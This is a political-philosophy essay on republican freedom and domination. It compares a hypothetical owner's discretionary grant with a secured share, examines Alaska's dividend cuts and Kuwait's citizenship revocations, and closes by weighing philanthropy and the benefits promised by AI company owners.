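Pettit's robustness argument against Cohen is that even a fair pattern of shares is not justice unless institutions secure it. Cohen's distinction between principles and rules allows the reply that institutions may be how a society achieves and keeps justice without being part of what justice is, just as a lock protects a painting without being part of it.

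Suppose ten castaways forage separately on an island, and by chance each finds six coconuts. The principle in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, which Miller quotes, gives no reason to object to these shares, because it applies only to unequal distributions that no choice, fault or desert can justify. Pettit would point out that it would be strange to say the castaways had established justice among themselves. But it would be just as strange to call their equal shares unjust. Pettit's objection is therefore more persuasive as an account of what it takes to establish justice than as a criticism of the shares.

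Cohen is also less attached to the bare pattern of shares than the objection suggests. Suppose one resident plants an orchard while his neighbour lets an identical plot go to weeds, and the owner cuts the first man's payment so that both end the year with equal incomes. Cohen would call this equality unjust because it ignores their choices. That judgement depends on what each man could have had if he had chosen differently. Pettit also looks beyond the shares people actually have, but he asks what would happen if someone other than the recipient chose differently.

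If justice depends on what people could have done for themselves, it is hard to see why it should not also depend on what others could do to them. Unless Cohen can justify this distinction, he must concede that the residents' exposure to the owner bears on justice as well as on the choice of rules. Pettit must concede that institutions can secure an unfair distribution as firmly as a fair one. The southerners' 40,000 is secure, so any complaint they have must be about the amount.

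## A giant who will almost certainly never interfere

If the owner is nearly certain to go on paying, her power over the residents hardly seems worth worrying about. Republicans still object to it, but several philosophers who also value freedom think what matters is how likely she is to use it.

### The gentle giant

Matthew Kramer, a legal and political philosopher at Cambridge, gave the critics an example in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003). As the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson describes it in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), a giant with overwhelming power lives reclusively, foraging and meditating. He could rule his neighbours but has no wish to. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates them, but denies that this makes them less free, because they go where they like and say what they like, and the giant is never going to interfere.

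Kramer shares his view of freedom with Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia. They call it "pure negative" because, on this view, a person is unfree to do something only if other people prevent her, or would if she tried. Her overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to her and how likely it is that someone would interfere. Unused power therefore reduces her freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely.

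Suppose a footpath crosses the giant's hill. A farmer who locked the gate at random on half the days of the year would take away much of people's freedom to walk there. The giant could block the path every day, but if the chance that he will is one in a million, walkers are about as free to use it as if he didn't exist.

Carter thinks this view and the republican one will nearly always agree in practice about how free people are and how to make them freer. Unchecked power usually makes interference likely, so someone who wants to make it less likely will mostly support the same laws as a republican. The gentle giant is a rare case where great power brings hardly any risk of interference. A thoroughly reliable owner would be another, and on the probability view her residents would be nearly as free as they would be under the charter.

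The giant's neighbours only need him to leave them alone, whereas the residents need the owner to keep providing for them year after year. If she forgets about them, they have nothing to live on. This is a reason to be careful in judging how small the risk is, but Carter and Kramer can accept it without changing their theory.

### Whether flattery can make people free

Pettit replies with a version of the argument about the slave who reads his master's moods. If a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, a resident could make himself freer by flattering the owner. In a 2011 article that Simpson quotes, Pettit insists that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

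Carter and Kramer answer that their view does not have this result, because it counts combinations of actions. Suppose the owner pays only the residents who praise her garden. A resident can praise it and collect 50,000, but he cannot keep quiet and collect the money. He is therefore less free than he would be under the charter, where he could call the garden hideous and still get paid. This is true even if he enjoys praising it, because on their view his freedom depends on what would happen if he stopped. The giant's neighbours don't have to do anything to keep him away, so they lose no such option.

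This is a good answer to the argument as Pettit puts it, but flattery sometimes has a permanent effect. Suppose one resident was so charming last summer that the owner would now go on paying him whatever he said about her. Carter and Kramer have to say that his charm has made him freer. Pettit would reject that, because the man is still at her mercy. But a prisoner who charms a guard into leaving the door unlocked has surely become freer. Pettit can point out that the prisoner escapes the guard's power, while the resident remains in the owner's. This returns the two sides to their disagreement over whether being in someone's power matters to freedom. Both can agree that a person who has to keep flattering is unfree, but that does not show that the giant's neighbours are unfree.

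*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response to Kramer and Carter leaves him with a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their best interests. Pettit could hardly accept this, because only people who objected to the owner's power would then be unfree.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggests that domination requires actual or attempted interference, which would mean that the giant does not yet dominate his neighbours. She worries that otherwise a devoted carer dominates a helpless patient simply because she could harm him. The philosopher M. Victoria Costa objects that a violent man would then not dominate a wife who avoids his blows by placating him. Carter and Kramer can at least say that this wife is unfree, because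 she cannot both stop placating him and stay unhurt.

### Thirty years of payments

A resident might want to know more about her grant than the risk that the owner will stop paying. Suppose her payments have a 3 per cent chance each year of ending for good. Under the smaller secured share, she would get 30,000 a year with a 0.2 per cent annual chance of losing it, since even a charter can collapse. These risks are invented, though real governments do cut payments of this kind.

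If the first payment is certain under both arrangements, the risk stays the same every year, and nothing replaces the payments once they end, then the second payment from the owner has a probability of 0.97, the third 0.97², and so on. The sum of all thirty probabilities is the number of payments a resident can expect on average, (1 − 0.97³⁰) ÷ 0.03, or about 20. For the secured share, with a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, the same sum is about 29. Neither figure is discounted, so 50,000 in the thirtieth year counts as much as 50,000 today.

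| | Owner's grant | Smaller secured share |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Yearly chance of ending for good | 3% | 0.2% |
| Expected number of payments in 30 years | 19.97 | 29.15 |
| Expected total | about 998,000 | about 874,000 |
| Chance of receiving all 30 payments | about 41% | about 94% |

The grant is worth about 124,000 more in expectation, although it is fifteen times as likely to end in any given year. Its yearly risk of ending would have to rise to about 4.1 per cent before the two had equal expected value.

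A cautious resident may still prefer the secured share, because under the grant she is more likely than not to lose her income at some point in the thirty years. But suppose the owner is as reliable as the charter, with a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping. The grant is then worth about 1,457,000 and is just as likely to last as the secured share, so caution gives her no reason to prefer 30,000 a year. Risk alone can therefore favour the grant, and a republican who still thinks the owner's society is unjust needs an objection that doesn't depend on risk.

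### Power without likelihood

Pettit separates two reasons to worry about someone like the owner. The first is that she might stop paying, which should worry people more the likelier it is. The second is that she has the power to stop, which is a reason for concern however unlikely she is to use it.

The chance that someone will take your income this year is the chance that she wants to, multiplied by the chance that she would succeed if she wanted to. The reliable owner has a 0.2 per cent chance of wanting to and would be certain to succeed, so the risk is 0.2 per cent. A resident under the charter might have a spiteful neighbour who has a 50 per cent chance of wanting his income in any given year, but courts so good that the neighbour would succeed only 0.4 per cent of the time. Half of 0.4 is 0.2, so this resident runs the same risk.

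The probability view treats the two residents alike, but republicans do not, because they care separately about what would happen if the other person turned hostile. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that republicans do not object to probability as such. They want protection that would make interference as unlikely as possible if a powerful person wanted to interfere, however unlikely she is to want to. The spiteful neighbour would almost certainly fail if they tried to interfere, but nothing would stop the owner or the giant.

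How much does this difference matter if both residents will probably live the same life? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only the black children. Pettit can say that all the smaller children are in the bully's power, but the black children are in far more danger. That seems right, but most people would help the black children first. The example suggests that being in someone's power is a real complaint, though usually a smaller one than being in danger.

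In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) offers a compromise, arguing that domination lowers the quality of people's freedom but not the amount. Residents under a reliable owner would have as many options as under an equally generous charter, but their freedom would be worth less to them. A critic of the grant can use this idea without claiming that the giant blocks anyone's path, provided he can say what value is missing.

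In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, and that everyone has a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains, this kind of inferiority depends on how people respond to power. One person subordinates another when she uses or welcomes her greater power, or when the weaker person submits to it. Submission can include feeling grateful to the powerful person for using her power kindly. The owner's residents may well feel grateful when the money arrives, so Kolodny has an objection to her grant even if there is no chance that it will end. His objection to a giant whom nobody thinks about is much weaker.

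Pettit replies that a change of attitude would be enough to remove the wrong Kolodny describes. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, Kolodny's complaint would no longer apply, even though the law would be the same. If an owner were embarrassed by her position and the residents took the money without a thought, Kolodny's objection might not apply to her either, but Pettit's still would.

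### A majority that could combine

Pettit's objection to the owner may rule out too much. The spiteful neighbour could not take anyone's secured share by himself, but 501 of the 1,000 residents could take it together if a simple majority is enough to amend the charter. Only their goodwill seems to prevent them. The political scientist Keith Dowding called an earlier version of this difficulty the coalition problem. For any person, some group of others could always combine to stop her from doing what she wants.

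Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. If one master wants to interfere and the other two are too kind to help, the slave clearly depends on the kindness of those two. Simpson argues that even if the first master becomes kind as well, the slave is still at the masters' mercy, because only their goodwill protects him, and Pettit's demand for robustness rules out relying on goodwill.

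Simpson applies the same argument to a real setting. A young Dalit, a member of the Indian castes once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not several. If all the villagers came to reject the caste system, he could draw his water without fearing for his safety. But he would still be unfree by Pettit's standard, because only the villagers' convictions would have changed, and those don't count as protection. If Simpson is right, nobody who lives among other people can be free by that standard, including kings and generals.

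Republicans might answer that a scattered crowd has no power until it organises. Simpson thinks Pettit cannot give this answer, because he relies on the people, who are not organised either, to keep the state in check, by revolution if necessary. If scattered people have the power to resist a government, they also have the power to crush a neighbour, and if they lack the power to resist, the government is their master.

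Kolodny raises a similar objection. He thinks you would quite plausibly suffer interference if every other person and group turned against you, and he concludes that domination, as republicans understand it, is inescapable.

### Lovett and Pettit's answer

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could team up do not always have the power to act as a team. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live along her route could overpower her together. Suppose two of them want to. As things stand, they cannot, because neither knows what the other wants and they have not agreed on a time or place. Asking around would be risky, since most of the neighbours would be appalled. The two would have power over her only if, as soon as they both wanted to overpower her, they could find out that they shared this wish and work out how to act on it.

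Sometimes people are in that position. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate her even if nobody says a word, because they all know that if one of them tells her to get out, the others will back him up.

Ignorance can take away a power even though kindness, also a state of mind, cannot. Kolodny objects that a lack of awareness is hardly an external constraint, but a burglar who doesn't know the combination to a safe can't open it, while a reformed burglar who knows it still can. Kolodny adds that people are likely to discover a power they have together. Pettit grants this, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

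The case of the three masters is more awkward. Lovett and Pettit admit that three people might find it so easy to team up that the slave would have good reason to fear them, even though they did not yet dominate him. He would fear the probability that they will become able to interfere. This is sensible, but it makes his complaint sound much more like one that Carter and Kramer would recognise.

Lovett and Pettit also deny that people who can resist a government must have power over one another. In a healthy democracy, people can be expected to join a protest if the government cancels an election, and to turn on anyone who urges them to ransack a neighbour's house. The habits that make people ready to defend the constitution also make them hard to recruit for an attack on an individual.

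### Whether the answer covers a vote

This is convincing about mobs, but a majority that wants someone's secured share does not need to form a mob. The jogger is fairly safe because her would-be attackers can't easily find each other, and voting removes that obstacle. Under the charter, a resident who wants to cut off his neighbours can propose an amendment. Everyone knows the date of the vote, and people who agree with him can support him in secret, without having to trust one another.

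How much power this gives a majority depends on how the residents divide. If people who agree about the payments disagree about most other things, someone has to gather 501 votes anew for each proposal, and no group can count on getting its way. But suppose that 600 residents belong to one church and 400 to another, and the 600 have long complained about paying the 400. The 600 are then much like the white customers in the café, and by Lovett and Pettit's own account they dominate the 400. So Lovett and Pettit's answer distinguishes the owner from a majority only if the majority's membership changes from one issue to the next.

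Equal votes do not solve this problem. Simpson points out that a gang member may have as much influence over the gang as anyone else and still have no control when the others decide to attack him. Kolodny can distinguish the owner from the 600 more easily, because no individual among the 600 has more votes than anyone in the minority. But he measures voting power by assuming that every pattern of votes is equally likely. He accepts that, by this measure, a permanent minority can have equal influence and never win, so equal influence would do little to reassure the 400.

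A charter can do more for them than give them votes. It could require any change in the payments to apply to everyone alike, so the 600 could not cut off the 400 without losing their own money. It could also require two votes, a year apart, to change that rule. The 600 might still get their way, but they would have to stay united for a year while their opponents argued with them and went to court. These obstacles do not depend on the majority's kindness, and the owner faces no comparable ones.

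Nobody can say exactly how many such obstacles are enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that the protection it requires is too vaguely defined to say for certain. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that a particular charter makes its citizens free. But it doesn't help the owner, because her residents have no protection from her at all, which falls short however vague the standard is.

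Simpson draws a different lesson, that nobody can be free without relying on other people's civic virtue. On that view, the residents could rely on the owner's virtue too, and she might well deserve their trust. But under the charter, a resident who is worried about his payment can do more than hope or flatter. If 520 residents support a harmful amendment and 480 oppose it, he can defeat it by changing the minds of any 21 supporters. Under the grant, he has only the owner to persuade.

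## State payments that can be cut: Alaska and Kuwait

Each autumn Alaska sends nearly every resident, including children, the same payment. Since 2016 the state's politicians have set the amount each year, so anyone who wants a larger payment has to persuade the legislature. Kuwait gives its citizens far more, but its hereditary ruler, the emir, governs without a parliament, and his government has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people.

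### How Alaska's dividend works

Alaskan voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, when the state expected large oil revenues. They amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues into the fund. The state may invest that money but cannot spend it without another amendment. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, argued that this revenue belonged to future generations as well as to living Alaskans. He also wanted to stop the government from wasting it, as Winfree (2017) recounts in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the state supreme court's ruling on the dividend. The dividend comes out of the fund's income, which lacks that constitutional protection.

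The first dividend law, passed in 1980, favored long-term residents. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, it gave every adult $50 for each year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A resident of 21 years would have received $1,050, and a resident of one year $50. The United States Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982, and the legislature replaced it with equal payments, starting at $1,000. When legislators later tried to make newcomers wait two years for their first payment, a court blocked that too. The southerners under the two-district charter had no court to protect them in this way.

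State law also contains a formula for the size of the payment. The corporation that manages the fund adds up the fund's net income over the last five years and takes 21 per cent of the total, which is roughly one average year's income. Half of that goes to dividends, which the state divides equally among everyone eligible. If the fund had earned $3 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $15 billion, 21 per cent of it would be $3.15 billion, and half of that would be $1.575 billion. Shared among 630,000 people, that would be $2,500 each. Because the formula uses five years of income, one bad year in the markets has a limited effect on the payment.

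### The veto and the court

For more than thirty years the legislature followed the formula. In May 2016 it followed it again and approved about $1.362 billion, but the state was short of money, and in June Governor Bill Walker cut the sum to $695.65 million by veto. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022 instead of the $2,052 the formula would have given. The legislature could have overridden the veto if three-quarters of its members had agreed, but it met in July and did not hold a vote.

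State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment puts the fund's income into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that this exception allowed the legislature to send the income straight to residents under a standing law. The legislature would then not vote on the money each year, and a governor would have nothing to veto.

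The court disagreed unanimously. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue, or reserve it in advance for a particular purpose. The people who wrote it in the 1950s considered this "a fiscal evil" because they wanted the governor and the legislature to take responsibility for all state spending every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the mineral revenue that goes into the fund, but Winfree found no exception for the fund's income. The words about income allow the legislature to choose a different account for the money, but not to promise it to anyone. He added that dedicating the income would have been a large change to the state's budget, yet hardly anyone had discussed it in 1976, either in the legislature or in the newspapers. The dividend therefore has to compete for money each year like any other state programme.

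The court did not consider whether the dividend was good policy. Its ruling left the formula on the statute book, but residents cannot enforce it, so the dividend is legally a discretionary grant. An eligible Alaskan can insist only on receiving the sum the state has announced, and on that sum being the same as everybody else's.

A republican may still have some sympathy for the ruling, because locking in the payment would limit what voters can decide. In Alaska, the voters and the recipients are mostly the same people.

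### Ten years of smaller payments

Since 2017 the legislature has set the dividend itself, and in every year shown here it has paid less than half of what the formula would have given.

| Year | Paid to each person | Approximate formula amount | Share of formula amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 | 47% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,900 | 34% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3,500 | 49% |
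| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,900 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 | 33% |

Most of the formula amounts are estimates. Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017) applied the formula to the state's own data after an Anchorage resident complained that officials would not publish the result. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the governor's proposals to pay the formula amount, as reported in Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* and Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The 2025 figure is the governor's proposal as reported in KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from a budget presentation to the Alaska Legislature. The 2024 payment includes $298 of energy relief and the 2026 payment includes $200, so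 the dividends themselves were an even smaller share of the formula amount. According to KMXT, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation.

In the years between, the payment varied considerably. The Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025) lists $1,600 for 2018, $1,606 for 2019, $992 for 2020, $1,114 for 2021 and $3,284 for 2022. An Alaskan planning a budget could not have predicted much about the next year's payment from the current one.

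Barbara Haney, an economist writing in Alaska Watchman (2026), calculates that the cuts have cost each eligible Alaskan $32,683. She assumes that every recipient would have invested the missing money in American shares and never withdrawn any of it, and she leaves out what the state bought with it. The fund pays for more than half of state operations in an ordinary year, so Alaskans got some of the benefit of that money through schools and roads.

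Poorer Alaskans lost a larger share of their income to the cut, though. In 2026 a family of four received about $9,800 less than the formula would have given them. That is almost a fifth of a $50,000 income, but about 2 per cent of a $500,000 income. A personal income tax would have taken more from the richer family, but Alaska doesn't have one. So a poor Alaskan can complain about how the burden was divided, even if the people who decided it had every right to do so.

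### Whether the payers answer to the recipients

Many people had a say in the 2026 dividend. Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full formula amount, and a payment of roughly $3,800, which would have required drawing nearly $1.5 billion from savings, reached the floor of the state House. Three Republicans from the minority joined the majority in removing it, and the House chose about $1,500 instead, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of the three said the state could not afford more. The same budget added $148 million for public schools. The Senate wanted a $1,000 dividend and a $150 energy rebate, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026). The two chambers settled on a $1,000 dividend and a $200 energy rebate, which nearly 600,000 people were due to start receiving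 in October.

Dunleavy had won the governorship in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, but an Alaskan governor can only strike out or reduce what the legislature approves and cannot increase it. A governor can halve everybody's payment with the support of 16 of the 60 legislators, which is enough to block an override.

If the legislators answer to the recipients, we would expect them to be more generous when they face the voters. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks 2025) reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in others. The payment fell by more than half after the 2022 election, rose in 2024, fell again in 2025 and rose a little in 2026. But oil was expensive in 2022 and 2026, so the state also had more to give away in two of the three election years. Legislators who raise the payment before an election may also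 be trying to buy votes, which is a less admirable way of answering to people.

Even so, an Alaskan who wants a larger dividend can vote, campaign or stand for office, and the legislators who refuse him receive the same payment. His opponents' votes count no more than his, so on Pettit's view losing to them need not be domination, unless a fixed majority means that the same people lose every time. The dividend is also far smaller than the basic income Lovett has in mind, and too small to make most people dependent on whoever sets it. Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend it on tyres or a winter holiday, although others need it because food and fuel cost so much there.

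Dunleavy wants to go further and put a dividend into the state constitution. The Alaska OMB's *FY2027 Budget Overview and 10-Year Plan* (2026), from the governor's budget office, lists a "50/50" dividend among his proposals, which would give half of the fund's yearly payout to residents and half to government. Legislators could then change the split only if voters approved another amendment. This would make the dividend close to a secured share, but it would also make it harder for later voters to spend the money on schools instead.

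### Kuwait's benefits and who receives them

Kuwait's government also depends on oil revenue, but it provides its citizens with much more than a yearly cheque. They get free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and help with housing, and most citizens who work have a government job. The government sometimes pays them cash as well. In 2011 the emir marked two national anniversaries by ordering a payment of 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, to every citizen, along with free basic food for more than a year.

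Most people who live in Kuwait have never been included in the state's payments. About 1.5 million of the 4.5 million residents are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). The rest are mainly foreign workers and their families, who may spend their whole working lives in the country without becoming citizens. By most estimates, around 100,000 others are Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without nationality". Many of them descend from families who did not register as citizens when the state drew up its lists around independence in 1961. The Bidoon have no other country to go to, and they lack most of what citizens receive.

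Kuwait might rate highly on an outcome view that covers only citizens, but it would not on one that covers all residents. Whether everyone gets a fair share therefore depends as much on who is included in "everyone" as on what is fair.

For decades Kuwaiti citizens had some control over their rulers. They elected a National Assembly, the strongest parliament in the Gulf, which could block laws and question ministers in public. In May 2024 the emir, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet took over its powers and now make law by decree.

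### Withdrawing citizenship

The government had begun to withdraw citizenship on a large scale two months earlier. Basir's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (2026) puts the total at more than 71,059 people by April 2026, not counting the wives and descendants who lost their nationality with them. That is nearly 5 per cent of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens. Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026) reported a further large round in June, and The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reported another in October. The October round included a billionaire, so wealth evidently does not protect people from losing their citizenship.

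The government describes this as a review of nationality files. Some cases involve forged papers or a second passport, which Kuwaiti law forbids. A state is entitled to correct fraud, and Alaska prosecutes people who lie on their dividend applications.

Many others honestly followed the rules of the time. Kuwait used to let foreign women become citizens by marrying Kuwaiti men, and official figures show that 38,505 did so between 1993 and 2020. The government has since abolished this route and is cancelling citizenship that women obtained through it as far back as 1987.

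A person who loses Kuwaiti citizenship loses the passport, the right to vote in any future election and the legal claim to a citizen's benefits. Someone who gave up another nationality to become Kuwaiti may now have none. Basir mentions a businesswoman who had been Kuwaiti for nearly two decades and is among those who say they became "stateless overnight".

In 2025 officials promised that women who had become citizens by marriage would keep their social benefits. If the government honours that promise, such a woman may receive the same benefits as before, but she would no longer receive them as a citizen. She would receive them because officials had agreed to continue them. Her case resembles the comparison between the equal secured share and the owner's grant, except that a Kuwaiti citizen's share was never fully secure. Most people would think she has lost something important even if her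 income is the same, though on an outcome view the loss of her vote and passport can explain part of this.

The procedure gives a few people wide discretion. Soomro (2026), in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 individuals in latest review*, describes two routes that officials used in August. For six people, the interior minister recommended withdrawal, the cabinet approved it and the state issued decrees. For the other 24, a special committee chaired by the interior minister, Sheikh Fahad Yousef Saud al-Sabah, declared their citizenship lost. The law also allows the state to withdraw citizenship for conduct it considers harmful to public order or the national interest, which could easily include criticism of the government.

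Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of some critics. Kayhan's *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of Prominent Shia Cleric, Five Activists* reports that one of them was Lulwa al-Husainan, a human rights activist and outspoken critic of the interior minister. Kayhan is a hardline Iranian newspaper with its own interest in Kuwait's Shia politics, so its account calls for some caution. But even without knowing the motive in every case, a citizen can see that it would be safer to keep quiet about the minister. Republicans expect this sort of prudence from people with a master.

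### Four points of comparison

| | Alaska's dividend | Kuwait's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the payment? | An elected legislature, every year | The emir and his cabinet, with no parliament since May 2024 |
| Who can stop it? | The legislature, or the governor by veto unless three-quarters of legislators override him | The emir and his cabinet |
| What can a recipient do about it? | Vote, campaign, and go to court over eligibility or unequal treatment, but not over the formula amount | Complain to officials, with only a limited chance to appeal against losing citizenship |
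| Can the state withdraw membership? | It can change the rules of eligibility, within limits that courts enforce | Yes, by decree or committee decision, and dependants can lose it too |

Alaska also excludes some people. Newcomers have to wait, and since 1989 the legislature has refused the dividend to people convicted of felonies, generally for the years in which they are sentenced or in prison. It later extended this exclusion to some people with repeated lesser offences. Many Alaskans serving a felony sentence also cannot vote, so they have little say over a rule that costs them money. But the exclusion follows a criminal trial and normally ends. If a court overturns the conviction, the person can now ask the state to review the missed dividends, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

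The power to choose who receives a payment is more dangerous than the power to choose the amount. When Alaska's legislators cut the dividend, they cut it for nearly 600,000 people at once, most of whom are old enough to vote against them. Kuwait's government can end benefits for a few hundred people at a time by revoking their citizenship, while everyone else's benefits stay the same. The people who lose their benefits this way can also no longer object as citizens.

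Suppose the sole owner announced that 47 of her 1,000 residents, about Kuwait's proportion, had never really been residents. According to her new list, it would still be true that every resident received 50,000. If she divided the savings among the other 953, each would receive about 52,466 and have a reason not to question the removals. Under the equal secured share, she could not do this, provided that the charter also defined who counted as a resident.

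Alaska's payment is discretionary in law, but the people who decide it answer to the people who receive it. Kuwait shows why a guaranteed amount is not enough if the giver can decide who is entitled to it.

Neither case can settle whether a grant that never failed would be just. Alaska has cut its payment and Kuwait has cut people off, so someone who judges justice by outcomes can criticise both without appealing to power that goes unused. The closest test would be a Kuwaiti family that has kept its citizenship and all its benefits. But that family has watched its neighbours lose theirs, so if it feels insecure, it may be judging the risk correctly.

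## Benefits promised by the owners of AI

Kuwait's government can decide whom it provides for, and private donors nearly always can too. Several owners of AI companies have said that they, or their machines, will one day make everyone better off. Republican thinkers were arguing about generous private donors long before that, and we can use their argument to test what the AI companies have offered.

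### How a donor becomes a master

In the early 1880s George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town in Illinois for his workers. As Taylor describes it, he gave them houses with indoor plumbing and gas, vaccinations against smallpox, free schools and a park with a lake. Most working-class families at the time lived far worse. Pullman also banned alcohol, had homes inspected for cleanliness and restricted what people could say and print. He allowed one church, which he owned, and charged so much for its use that it usually stood empty. He kept other charities out of town.

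For the political scientist Robert Taylor, the exclusion of the other charities matters most. A donor can impose conditions when people have nowhere else to turn, much as the only employer in a town can. If many donors offer help and people can easily switch between them, a donor who makes humiliating demands will lose them to another. Pettit also grants, in *On the People's Terms*, that needy people may escape domination if so many benefactors are ready to help that they don't depend on any particular one.

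Taylor doesn't expect such conditions to arise by themselves. The state would have to tell people where they can get help, protect their freedom to move, and stop donors from agreeing on terms. If all five soup kitchens in a town agree to serve only people who pray first, a hungry atheist can't avoid that condition by going to another kitchen. Taylor would use competition law against such an agreement, even if working together saved the kitchens money. Where there are too few donors, he wants the state to offer help itself or pay for people to move.

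Taylor proposes this partly because a basic income is expensive. If the United States had turned all its public social spending outside health care into a basic income in 2013, each person would have received about $5,600, less than half the poverty line for a single adult. An AI boom could weaken that objection by making the country much richer. But it might also leave a few companies with most of the money, which would make his alternative harder to achieve too.

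Competition also affects donors and employers differently, because a baker who mistreats his apprentice loses her work when she leaves, while a donor who drives away a recipient saves money. Taylor's donors still have reasons to attract people, such as gratitude, status and the satisfaction of helping. These may be enough to stop them from demanding prayers, but they don't guarantee that anyone will give enough. Taylor therefore relies on competition to limit the conditions that donors can attach, but not to secure the amount. He accepts that private giving would fall short, because each donor can leave the job to others, so he wants the state to provide large subsidies.

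### Control over what donors pay for

More donors would not help if they all thought alike. In *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination*, the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt (2022) argues that people who run large foundations come from similar backgrounds and share ideas about what philanthropy should do. Someone who can refuse any one donor may still have to live with the priorities they have set together.

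Blunt adopts Lovett's conditions of dependence, imbalance and arbitrary power, but applies them to social institutions as well as to relations between individuals. He also counts power as arbitrary if the weaker party cannot contest the terms, even when everyone knows the rules and officials apply them impartially. The Gates Foundation gave away about $5 billion in 2020, little of it directly to poor people. In its first decade, nearly two-thirds of its money went to 20 organisations, including the World Health Organization and several large universities, and some of the 20 could have managed without it.

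The people those organisations serve are in a different position. The foundation helped create Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and used its own money to draw in contributions from governments. Blunt argues that this moved global health towards vaccines and new technology. Suppose the children in a village keep falling ill from dirty water. A vaccine may help them, but Blunt points out that clean water and sanitation might save more lives sooner and for less money. The villagers have no say in what gets funded, and neither the foundation nor the American regulators who supervise it answer to them.

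This shows more clearly that the villagers lack control than that anyone dominates them. If they had no pipes before the foundation came and still have none, they have gained a vaccine, and it is hard to name a choice of theirs that the foundation has interfered with. Blunt's case is stronger where a donor's money changes what others do, for instance by leading a government to buy vaccines with money it would have spent on pipes.

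Blunt also asks whether you would accept a life of luxury from a kind benefactor if you had to legally become his slave, even if you could rely on his promise to leave you alone. He suspects that you would refuse. Most people probably would, but a master is also allowed to beat or sell his slave, so someone could turn down that offer and still take the sole owner's 50,000.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, worries about donors who mean well and do good. In an interview with Wisehart (2022), *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, she describes how the Gates Foundation offered money to American states applying for federal education grants, provided that their plans matched its priorities for schools. This gave a rich donor influence over schools that citizens should control on equal terms, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials presumably wanted more money for children. Her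 article *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) extends this criticism to public-spirited giving that bypasses government. However, *Private virtues, public vices* (Boesch, 2024), a review of her book, reports that she accepts undemocratic giving in some cases where it counters a stronger undemocratic influence.

Her other concern is paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. One of her examples is a scholarship for students who agree to avoid alcohol, keep a curfew and have no guests in their rooms. The scholarship gives students an extra option and forces nobody to take it, yet she thinks it insults them. Boesch is less sure, because a donor might sincerely believe that these rules are part of a good education and that students can only see this once they have tried it. He wonders whether it is ever insulting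 to give according to an honest view of what is good.

Boesch seems right about a donor who funds one scholarship among hundreds. But if the sole owner sincerely believed in curfews and attached an eleven o'clock curfew to her payments, 1,000 people would live under it. That would harm them whether or not she meant to insult them.

### A gift or a debt

If a man takes your bicycle and then lets you ride it on Sundays, he hasn't been generous, because he owes you the bicycle and can't settle that debt by being kind when he feels like it. Kant, in a passage Forst quotes, doubts for the same reason that rich men are really beneficent when injustice made them rich. Loriaux explains in *Kant and Global Distributive Justice* that beneficence, for Kant, is a duty nobody can enforce and presupposes a baseline of justice.

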